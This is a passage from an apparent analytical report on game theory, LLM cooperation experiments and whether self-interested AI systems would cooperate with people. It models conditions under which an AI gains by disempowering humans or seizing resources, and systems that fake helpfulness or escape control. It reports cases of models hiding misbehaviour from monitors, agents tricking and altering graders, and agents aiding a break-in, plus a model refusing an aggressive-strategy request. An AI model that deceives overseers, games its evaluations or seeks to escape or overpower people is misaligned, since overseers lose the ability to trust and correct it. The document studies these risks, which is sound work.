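Training for good behaviour probably explains much of the rest. GPT-4o mini cooperated in games that were close to one-shot, and Qwen cooperated with shuffled partners. Both would be poor choices if the models were calculating their own payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, and wrote one only after Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, also attribute the models' usual cooperativeness to the curated text that companies train them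 on.

Tonini and Galke found that the structure of a tournament can still change how much models cooperate. They tested three small models that anyone can download, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Cogito, in groups of six copies of the same model. Players could leave a match early, and the instructions called the moves "action a" and "action b". Some tournaments had only individual scores, some had two rival teams of three that never played their own members, and some had rival teams whose members also played each other. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the last version, even on first meeting a stranger. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and the researchers suspect this is because it understood the game less well.

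A more direct approach is to examine a model's internal activity while it plays. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does this with a small DeepSeek reasoning model playing against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The model isn't told the name of the game or the opponent's strategy, so it has to infer them from the moves. If its internal activity tracks the type of opponent, that would be better evidence of calculation than its written reasons.

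### How much the wording matters

All of these experiments describe the game to the model in words, and the wording has a large effect. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral instructions. When told to exploit the other player as much as possible, all five models switched to always defecting. When told to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also defected nearly always, even though that is a bad way to maximise points in a long match with a reciprocating partner. An ordinary owner might give an agent roughly the same instruction.

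In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and varied only whether they presented this as plain prose, bullet points or a table. They ran each version 30 times, in ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet points than with the prose.

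The effect was just as striking against a partner that always cooperated. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Against such a partner, defecting earns 5 points a round and cooperating earns 3, so the model must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the prose.

The same change of layout moved cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing the display of the match history made little difference. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same game and the same four models, and keeps the setting that controls the randomness of their output fixed within each comparison.

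Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should claim no more than their checks can support, and that claims about language models in general need evidence from several families of models. Payne and Alloui-Cros's comparison of companies is the most vulnerable to this criticism because it used a single set of instructions. The differences it found between Gemini and GPT-4o mini might shrink or reverse with another wording. The finding that aggressive strategies do worse than chance in long matches without noise is better supported, since it held for eight newer models and three quite different ways of asking.

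Language models also differ fairly consistently from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compares twelve models with people, whose cooperation rates in experiments range from 20 to 50 per cent. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more than people do or not cooperating at all. Such models could easily switch from one extreme to the other when the instructions change, as GPT-5.2 did.

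### Larger groups

Zúñiga Bolívar noticed that his results seemed to conflict with those of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reported that newer models tended to produce worse results for everyone than older ones when the agents put individual gain first. He left open whether population size or the method of copying explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that the 2026 experiments used three games in which a whole group plays at once, rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

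In one of them, the public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute 1 point. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. If everybody contributes, each ends up with 2 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back half of its point in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64, so the temptation to keep the point is much greater in the larger group. Reciprocity is also harder to apply, because a player that stops contributing in order to punish one defector also hurts everyone else in the group.

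The researchers had each model write 512 strategies for the common good and 512 exploitative ones for each game, then put the strategies together in groups of 4 to 256. They compared three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. In the shared-resource game, heavy use by everyone exhausts the supply in a single round. The newer models' strategies came close to the worst possible result in this game unless most of the group had been written for the common good, while Llama's and Mistral's did better.

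Mistral's exploitative strategies behaved almost the same as its cooperative ones, so its better result doesn't mean that it was wiser. Claude and Gemini followed the instruction to exploit much more closely. DeepSeek R1 also complicates the comparison between older and newer models. It was the best of the six in the public goods game, and did well even when every strategy was supposed to be exploitative. The six models differ in size and training as well as age, so comparing them cannot show that progress itself makes models less cooperative.

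The effect of group size is better supported. In a revised version of the paper, Willis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in simulations of 512 users who tended to switch to whichever model and instruction had earned more. They ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations. The welfare figures below run from the worst result for the group to the best.

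| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Users choosing the common good, groups of 4 | Users choosing the common good, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk (half the group must contribute to avert a disaster) | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups did better partly because some of them consisted entirely of strategies written for the common good. These groups earned so much that other users copied their strategies. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of such strategies by chance, just as a tit-for-tat player among defectors rarely meets another.

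Willis and colleagues give the example of AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on how many requests it will accept. Each assistant serves its own user best by sending as many requests as it can, but this makes the service worse for all of them. The assistants in these simulations could not communicate, and they could not identify or exclude those overusing the service. The researchers suggest adding communication, reputations or limits on what an agent may do, but they have not yet tested whether any of these would work for language models.

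## Does cooperation among machines imply cooperation with humans?

In almost all of these tournaments, simulations and experiments, the players had the same payoffs, moved at the same speed and could punish each other equally hard. A person and an advanced AI system may be unequal in all three ways. Hall and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, both expect natural selection to make AI systems self-interested, but they disagree about how such systems would treat people.

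### Hall's argument

According to Hall, engineers currently decide which designs to copy, so machines evolve mainly towards working better. That will change when AI systems help to design their successors, because a system that tries to get its own ideas into the next generation will have an edge over one that only carries out a person's ideas. Hall therefore expects selection to favour self-interest, whether or not anyone likes it.

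Hall does not think self-interest is all bad. He points out that a creature that wants nothing for itself is hard to punish because it has nothing to lose. He hopes self-interested systems will find that behaving well benefits them, and he bases this hope on Axelrod. In his reading, the strategy that succeeds in a given population is often slightly nicer than the average one there. Once it has taken over, an even nicer one can succeed. The strategies have to come in this order, because the nicer ones from later populations would not survive in the earlier ones. Hall calls this progression the moral ladder.

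The mathematics supports being a little nicer than everyone else, but only up to a point. A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can displace constant defectors, and generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, does well once the defectors are gone. Unconditional cooperators are nicer than either, but when enough of them have drifted into a population, defectors can invade again.

Selection would also be slow to move AI systems up the moral ladder. In his 2000 essay, Hall warned that if people left AI systems to evolve consciences unaided, most AI societies would die off first because they wasted too much time fighting each other. He wanted people to build consciences in from the start. He also thought that a system able to read about the moral ladder would not have to learn it by trial and error, and could look for others that understood it and cooperate with them.

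- *Planning far ahead.* Early chess programs would take a pawn with the queen because their search stopped one move before the opponent took the queen. A system that looks further ahead can expect others to discover its cheating, and Hall thinks discovery becomes more likely as the minds around it become more intelligent.
- *A long life.* A system that does not expect to die cannot count on death to save it from retaliation.
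- *Long memories.* AI systems could inherit one another's experience and keep track of many more partners than people can.
- *Proof of good faith.* By publishing its goals, a system could show others that it means to keep its word.

Hall expected such traits to survive however much the systems redesigned themselves, because a system that understood the traits' value would have no reason to remove them. He thought it reasonable to expect that in fifty years AI systems would be the only really moral creatures and people would be learning morals from them.

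Hall uses the economic law of comparative advantage to extend the argument from machines to people. Suppose a skilled worker can make eight simple parts or four complicated ones an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the worker makes 64 simple parts and Joe makes eight complicated ones. They trade twelve simple parts for the eight complicated ones. The worker ends up with parts that would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe with parts that would have taken him twelve. Hall concludes that AI systems would gain by trading with people however productive they became.

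He also lists reasons for doubt. Military and corporate systems will probably start out aggressive or selfish. Differences in ability among AI systems could be much greater than those among people, which could cancel the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity. (The gap between an AI system and a person could be greater still.) He even considers that AI systems might refuse to deal with people because people are so dishonest, and says people would deserve it.

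### Hendrycks's reply

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that reciprocity with people makes sense for AI systems only while people can benefit them. A self-interested system helps someone only if it expects to gain more than it gives up. Systems about as capable as people might often expect this, but far more capable systems would find little to gain. He notes that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity may emerge among AI systems, but argues that it would not extend to people.

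Concern for reputation may not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans. A system benefits from being known as helpful to people if those who might help it in return care about that, but other AI systems might not.

Other evolutionary routes to altruism also favour AI systems helping each other over helping people. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and copies of a program are closely related to each other but not to any person. Hendrycks writes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want to be treated as they treat cows. He states Hamilton's rule backwards (relatedness must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit), but his conclusion holds because a person's relatedness to a program is about zero. Group selection favours cooperation within a group that competes with others, but a mixed group of people and AI systems will win only if the people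 add something. Otherwise the AI systems do better by leaving. He compares cooperation of this kind to that of chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops. Programs that evolved handshakes in simulations also defected against outsiders.

Hall also has an argument that does not depend on reciprocity. He thinks people have become morally better mostly because they have become smarter, and that AI systems will do the same. Hendrycks replies that this argument holds only if three things are true: moral claims can be right or wrong and reason can discover which, AI systems applying the correct ones would be good for people, and systems that know what is right will do it. He thinks relying on all three would be foolish. For example, a powerful system that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy and replace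 them with happier beings.

Hendrycks's argument has a gap too. He grants that reciprocity can be a habit or an inherited disposition, without calculation. A disposition to help that evolved while people were useful might therefore outlast their usefulness, much as some people look after animals that can never repay them. How long it would last depends on how much the habit disadvantages the systems that have it and how strongly the systems compete.

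### Partners of unequal value

Neither writer puts numbers on the disagreement, so the following model is this report's own. An AI system and its partner meet repeatedly. In each round, the AI can help its partner, which lowers the AI's own payoff by c, and the partner's help raises the AI's payoff by b. The partner keeps helping as long as the AI does and stops for good if the AI stops.

If the AI helps every time, it gains b − c a round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds, where w is the chance of another round. If it never helps, it gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

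(b − c) ÷ (1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

This is the condition for equal players, with the payoffs rewritten in terms of help. The condition is the same if the partner plays tit-for-tat instead. Setting c = 1 gives the following thresholds.

| What the partner's help is worth to the AI (b) | Lowest w at which helping pays | Average length of such a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.3 rounds |
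| 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 rounds |
| below 1 | none | – |

Hall is right in the upper rows of the table and Hendrycks is right in the last row. If a relationship is long enough, reciprocity can persist even after a partner's help has lost much of its value. But once that help is worth less than what an agent must give up to earn it, reciprocity fails however long the relationship lasts.

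The only payoffs in this condition are the AI's own. Suppose a person values the AI's help at 50 and gives up 1 to earn it. The person would cooperate at any w above 0.02, but the AI's threshold would be no lower. The value of b also depends on the AI's alternatives. If a second AI would do the person's job in exchange for help that requires the first AI to give up half a unit, the person's work is worth at most half a unit to the first AI, however useful it is.

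Hall's trading example fits this model. The skilled worker gives Joe twelve simple parts, which take an hour and a half to make, for eight complicated ones, which would take two hours. So c/b is 0.75, and if either could take the goods without giving any in return, the worker would have a reason to be honest when w is at least 0.75. If the worker were a thousand times faster, the ratio would stay the same, but the parts given to Joe would take 5.4 seconds to make and those received would save 7.2 seconds. The worker would gain 1.8 seconds from Joe's whole day of work. Even if Joe accepted eight simple parts, the fewest worth his while, the gain would be only 3.6 seconds. If placing the order and checking the parts took longer than that, the worker would be better off without Joe. The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it leaves out the time spent dealing with a much slower partner.

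### Partners who respond slowly

An AI system may act many times while a person reads one message. Suppose the partner responds only after n rounds. By withholding help, the AI saves c now and loses b only if the two are still dealing with each other n rounds later. The chance of that is w multiplied by itself n times, so the condition becomes

wⁿ ≥ c/b.

| Value of the partner's help (b, with c = 1) | Lowest w, response after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
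|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.986 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.991 | 0.9990 |

If an AI acts once a second and a person responds after an hour, n is 3,600, and w has to be above 0.9996 even when b is 4. This is less demanding than it looks, because it requires only a one-in-four chance that the relationship will outlast the delay. A bookkeeping program that will probably be serving the same company next year easily meets this condition. Delay harms cooperation most where partners change quickly.

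Slow partners also have to punish for longer. If an AI withholds help every second for an hour before the person notices, it saves 3,600 units. At b = 4, it loses only 4 units if the person then withholds help for one round. The person has to withhold help for at least 900 rounds, or a quarter of an hour, to cancel the AI's gain. Tit-for-tat retaliates once for each defection, which works only if the player can retaliate as fast as its partner defects.

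### When one side can end the game

Suppose that the AI can disable its partner for good, so that it need not fear retaliation, and take what the partner owned, which is worth X to the AI. Keeping the peace now pays only if

(b − c) ÷ (1 − w) ≥ X.

When w is 0.99 and c is 1, continued cooperation is worth 300 to the AI if b is 4, but only 10 if b is 1.1. In the second case, reciprocity requires w to be at least 0.91, so the AI easily passes that test. It would still gain by ending the game and seizing its partner's possessions if they were worth more than 10. The risk of failure gives the partner some protection. If a failed attack would cost the AI everything and the possessions were worth 100, the AI would need a better than 10 per cent chance of success to gain by attacking.

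Long-term planning, which Hall expected to keep AI systems honest, may not help here. Suppose the spoils are a source of income, such as a power station, that yields x a round for as long as the partnership would have lasted. Then X equals x/(1 − w), and peace is worthwhile only if b − c is at least x, because a longer future raises the value of continued cooperation and the value of the stolen property by the same factor. In the trading example, dealing with Joe saves the skilled worker half an hour a day. If the worker is a program, a second copy working at Joe's bench would add eight hours of skilled work a day. Hall himself observes that each of two agents would rather control a resource than leave it to the other, unless their goals are identical.

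Whether an AI would gain by attacking humans depends partly on what it could take. Hall cites 2006 World Bank figures in which land, other natural resources, factories and roads make up only about a fifth of the wealth per person in rich countries. The rest is in people's skills and institutions, which an attack would destroy. That is a strong reason for peace if the AI needs them, but an AI with no use for them would consider only the fifth it could take.

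People can end the game too, by switching the AI off. If the AI faces a 5 per cent chance of this in every round, w falls from 0.99 to 0.94 and the value of peace at b = 4 falls from 300 to about 50. Each side's ability to strike gives the other more reason to strike first. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that people and AI systems will probably be in this position under present law. They describe a prisoner's dilemma without the repetition that made reciprocity work, in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would badly harm both.

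### Dependence on people

One reply to Hendrycks is that AI systems need people and will for some time. People build, power and repair the data centres, and people or companies own the property and sign the contracts. All of this raises b. Lo and Zhao quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that because machines depended on people, they would probably treat them kindly.

Lo and Zhao's model shows why AI systems that depend on people may still not help them. Suppose some systems spend resources on keeping people healthy and prosperous, and people then maintain the data centres for every system alike. The systems that did nothing benefit equally and have more resources left for making copies, so they displace the ones that helped. Helpful systems spread only if people favour them over the others.

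In the model, people do this mainly by restoring systems after a breakdown that has stopped a whole family of them at once. Each copy either gives up a share k of its resources to serve people or spends everything on replication. After a failure, people restore a copy that served them with probability s, and one that did not with probability 1 − s. Serving people therefore works like an insurance policy. A family of systems does best in the long run if some of its copies pay the premium and others do not. If people offer no rewards between failures, selection favours this share of helpful copies:

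p/k − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) ÷ (2s − 1),

where p is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI systems and a is the systems' capacity to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them. (A result below zero means that no copies help, and one above 1 means that all do.) With p at 5 per cent and k at 10 per cent, the formula gives these shares.

| How often people judge a copy correctly (s) | Systems cannot restore themselves | They have a fifth of people's capacity | They have half of people's capacity |
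|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 45% | 24% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |

Even if the systems depend on people completely and people never misjudge them, half of the copies help no one. Helping also disappears well before the systems can do everything that people do for them. When failures are rarer, at 2 per cent, it disappears once the systems have a fifth of people's capacity. It can disappear even if the systems don't get better at repairs, because as their population grows, each one gets a smaller share of the same amount of human help.

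Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour AI systems that give too little help to keep the human population from shrinking. If the systems cannot restore themselves, this problem partly corrects itself, because fewer people can make fewer repairs and the AI population collapses before it can drive people to extinction. This check does not apply to systems that can restore themselves. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the failures, people and helpful AI systems reinforced each other's growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases. In the rest, too little help had evolved by then to guarantee that the human population would keep growing.

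The reply that AI systems depend on people therefore holds only if the systems cannot get power, hardware and repairs as cheaply without people, and if people direct their support to the systems that treat them well. It stops holding once the systems can do a substantial part of the work themselves, which in the model may be half or less. The model cannot predict when that will happen, and Lo and Zhao treat its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

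### People choose which systems to copy

In a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks's paper leapt to extreme conclusions without a formal model. He said such a model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AI systems will evolve to please people, at least for a while. Second, some buyers may want ruthless systems, but most employers don't look for ruthless assistants.

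He also suggested contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results. If AI systems don't mind risk, such contracts could get the best achievable work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will do somewhat less than they should, and if they stop working altogether, people can stop investing in them. Choosing the right results to reward is difficult. Hendrycks describes an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

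In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more descendants than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Domestic animals meet these conditions as well as wild ones do, but breeders have made many dog breeds docile by choosing which dogs reproduce. People likewise decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will be selfish fits blind selection but does not follow when people do the selecting.

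Boudry and Friederich also apply this argument to competitive markets. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts penalised airlines for accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes or nuclear reactors, because it can go wrong in many more ways and its developers understand it less well. They also note that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want aggressive dogs and armies may want lethal machines. Markets protect the people who have influence in them, so a customer who wants an agent that cheats strangers may well get one.

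Selectors can reward only what they observe. In one of Hendrycks's examples, Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions only during the test. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Lo and Zhao show that no intention to hide is necessary. In another part of their model, four types of system compete, and people penalise those they judge to be unhelpful. A system loses 10 per cent of its growth by helping people, 15 per cent by appearing to help, and 20 per cent by escaping people's control. People misjudge one in ten helpful systems and one in ten selfish ones. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these losses or penalties.

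| Penalty, as a share of growth | Selfish | Helpful | Appears helpful | Escapes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Selfish |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Appears helpful |

Real helpfulness wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A harsher penalty backfires because it also falls on helpful systems that the judges get wrong, while systems that only appear helpful avoid it. The judges' accuracy matters more than the penalty's severity. According to the same formulas, if the judges were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, helpful systems would win at any penalty above about 11 per cent. But if appearing helpful lowered a system's payoff no more than being helpful did, no penalty would work as long as the judges made any mistakes.

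Lo and Zhao cite cases in which AI systems behaved like the losing and winning types in that table. When developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it. During an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, some 1,200 agents put much of their effort into working out how the grading software judged them and how to trick or alter it. Around 700 of them also helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

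Someone also has to check whether AI systems are helpful. This takes effort, but everyone gains from helpful systems, including people who don't check them. In the model, people who don't check replace those who do if the benefits are shared equally. If those who check keep some of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it at the start.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They add that intelligent systems might then direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That may be true, but the systems' choices would not necessarily favour people.

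Helpful behaviour bred under human control might take a while to disappear. In one of Lo and Zhao's calculations, people stop distinguishing between helpful and selfish systems, and helping reduces growth by 5 per cent. If a new generation of systems appears about every six months, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 per cent of its original value within one human generation. The change is much slower where people continue to favour helpful systems. In three simulated cases, the helpful share was still at least 87 per cent after one human generation, although it was falling towards a level between 20 and 48 per cent. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level.

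Human selection answers Hendrycks's argument only if people control which systems get copied, can tell good behaviour from a good imitation of it, and care how the systems treat third parties. The answer holds for as long as people keep that control and for some time afterwards, which could be a few decades or several centuries, depending on how people respond and how quickly the systems are replaced.

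### Law and institutions

A court can punish a wrongdoer that the victim could not hurt. In the model of unequal partners, suppose that institutions detect a failure to cooperate with probability d and then impose a loss of F. The AI now does well to cooperate if

wⁿb + dF ≥ c.

Of the three replies, only institutional penalties still work when people have nothing to offer. If the partner's help is worth nothing (b = 0), cooperating costs c = 1, and defection has a one-in-ten chance of detection, a penalty of 10 is enough. Hall's point about self-interest applies here too, since an institution can deter only a system that has something to lose.

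This helps to explain the remedy Salib and Goldstein propose for their prisoner's dilemma. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both, turning a single confrontation into a repeated game. In the model, a system that can keep what it earns has a higher b, one with legal protection against its partners may expect a longer future, and one with property has something a court can take.

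However, the proposal weakens the reply from dependence. A system that owns property can buy its own power and repairs, and in Lo and Zhao's model that ability eroded helpfulness. Rights could therefore make AI systems more cooperative in the short run but less dependent on people in the long run. Which effect is stronger depends on whether courts can still enforce a judgment against a rich and capable system.

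Hendrycks is pessimistic about reciprocity, but he thinks institutions are among the more promising ways to make AI systems cooperate. He draws on what anthropologists call reverse dominance hierarchies, in which cooperators band together to stop a strong individual from exploiting them. Coalitions of AI systems could do this alongside human regulators. He also warns that giving each system a good goal is not enough, because the parts of an organisation develop interests of their own. Company departments, for example, try to preserve themselves and make the rest of the company need them. A coalition of AI systems that polices others on behalf of people could also develop its own interests.

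If the police are AI systems, they need a reason to punish another system for cheating a person, and Hall's openness would not give them one. A system's published goals might show that it always keeps its word to other AI systems but exploits people whenever it can. Other AI systems could still trust it completely. PrudentBot, which cooperates with its own copies and exploits unconditional cooperators, already works much like this.

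In his 2000 essay, Hall discusses a rule that might fill the gap: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vernor Vinge credited the rule to the mathematician I. J. Good, but Hall reports that nobody has found it in Good's writings. An AI system that expects people or later AI systems to become more powerful than itself has an obvious interest in such a rule. But treating people well helps the system only if its successors find out and reward it, and they have a reason to reward it only if they expect to be overtaken themselves. The rule gives no protection against a system that expects to remain the most powerful.

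## Experiments and market data on machines and people

Hall's and Hendrycks's arguments concern AI systems that do not exist yet, but people have been playing these games against existing programs for years, often for money. In most of the experiments, the person is a player who can repay or punish the program. In other experiments, and in at least one real market, programs deal with each other and people outside the game bear the consequences.

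### Programs that learned to cooperate with people

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues looked for a learning program that could cooperate with people in many games, not only the prisoner's dilemma. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in repeated games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in many other games. A program called S++ ranked first or second on every measure.

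S++ has a set of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, the payoff per round it currently treats as achievable. It discards the strategies that could not reach this level, follows one of the others for several rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards what it has just earned. Two copies of S++ soon cooperate with each other. But when S++ played four games with people, the pairs reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

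The researchers then let the players send each other ready-made messages before each round. Their new program, S#, announces what its current strategy is about to do and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games through a screen that hid who or what the partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, mainly because people tended to break off successful cooperation and did not always keep their promises.

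So a program can cooperate with people even if nobody built it to be kind to them. But in Chicken, a game in which each player does best if the other gives way, S++ (which supplies the strategies of S#) starts by trying to bully its partner and settles for a fair arrangement if the partner resists. Against a learning program that gives in, it keeps bullying and earns more than the other program. The volunteers could lower the score of S# by refusing to cooperate. S# would probably treat people who could not do this more like the weaker program than like the volunteers.

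Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 first against simple programs and then against people. One program defects in the first round and cooperates in the next nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the match, as the grim trigger strategy does. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points, while tit-for-tat would have earned 74. That score depends on the partner continuing to cooperate while being exploited, which few people would do. When the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

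In the experiment with people, 195 participants each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. The researchers told them their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. One group played the ordinary model, and the other played a version that had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. Predicting first raised people's scores in the coordination game by about three-quarters of a point per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made joint cooperation slightly more common but left people's scores about the same.

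No two people played each other in this study, so it cannot show whether people treated GPT-4 differently from a human partner. Its results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and of the five later models Pal and colleagues examined, only GPT-4o still played grim trigger.

### When people know that the partner is a machine

The volunteers who played S# did not know when they were facing a program. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithm exploitation* that later research found such cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew. The researchers ran their own experiments to find out why. Americans played a single round of one of several games, either with another person or with an AI agent that the researchers described as developed to reason much as people do. The agent cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

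In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either shares, which gives each player 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated this game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

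| Game and role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

The Americans trusted the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, and then took advantage of it. They did not seem to want to beat the machine for its own sake, because they cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with people (80 per cent against 86) in another game, where defecting on a cooperator puts a player ahead but earns that player fewer points than cooperating would. Those who exploited a person reported feeling guilty, but those who exploited the AI mostly did not.

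A first player in the Trust game gets 30 points for stopping. Trusting the second player gives 70 points if that player shares and nothing otherwise, so it gives a higher expected score only if the chance of sharing is above 43 per cent. On these figures, an AI would expect about 24 points from trusting an American who knows it is an AI, while a human first player would expect about 52. In Japan the AI would expect 39. A purely self-interested AI would therefore trust the Japanese participants and not the American ones, even if it had no preference between the two countries.

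The Japanese data don't clearly support the paper's claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. Fewer second players shared with the AI than with a person there too, and the sample was too small to tell a modest effect from chance. The difference between the countries in the Trust game looks solid. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans who had done so rated theirs at 0.7.

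All of this concerns single meetings, in which the AI could not respond to the other player's choice. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At two British universities, 234 participants each played seven matches against GPT-5.2 or against other participants, and knew which. After each round, the chance of another was 0.8, and the payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0. Some participants could chat with their partner in ordinary language.

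| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | before the first round of a match | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 83% |
| Another person | before every round | 69% |

With chat, people cooperated with the machine at least as much as with each other. GPT-5.2 played most like tit-for-tat. It nearly always opened by cooperating, rarely defected first, and punished a defection for longer than people do. This reduces the payoff from exploiting it, which may be why the American pattern did not reappear. People had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with each other, so the comparison is imperfect. There were also no pairs of people without chat, so the 45 per cent could partly reflect people cooperating less because their partner was a machine.

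The strategies that people used are more worrying than the totals. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at 40 per cent. Against GPT-5.2 nobody seems to have used it, and 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally. Suppose a chatbot instead defected in every round. It would average 185 points a match against unconditional cooperators, compared with the 150 it would get from anyone by cooperating. If the other 60 per cent of people retaliated for ever after one defection, it would average 137 across everyone, so it would do better to cooperate. If they forgave as readily as win-stay, lose-shift does, it would average 158, so it would do better to defect. The 40 per cent is an estimate from matches in which cooperation rarely broke down, and some of those people would surely have retaliated if GPT-5.2 had defected. Still, GPT-5.2's cooperation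 had made people easier to exploit, much as unconditional cooperators accumulate in a population of tit-for-tat players.

People are less generous to machines when they can choose partners and bargain over terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were shown to the others as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned 18 per cent less per round, about 73 pence compared with 88. They missed a few more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf, so someone who sends an AI agent to bargain could earn less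 because others see it as AI, however good the agent is.

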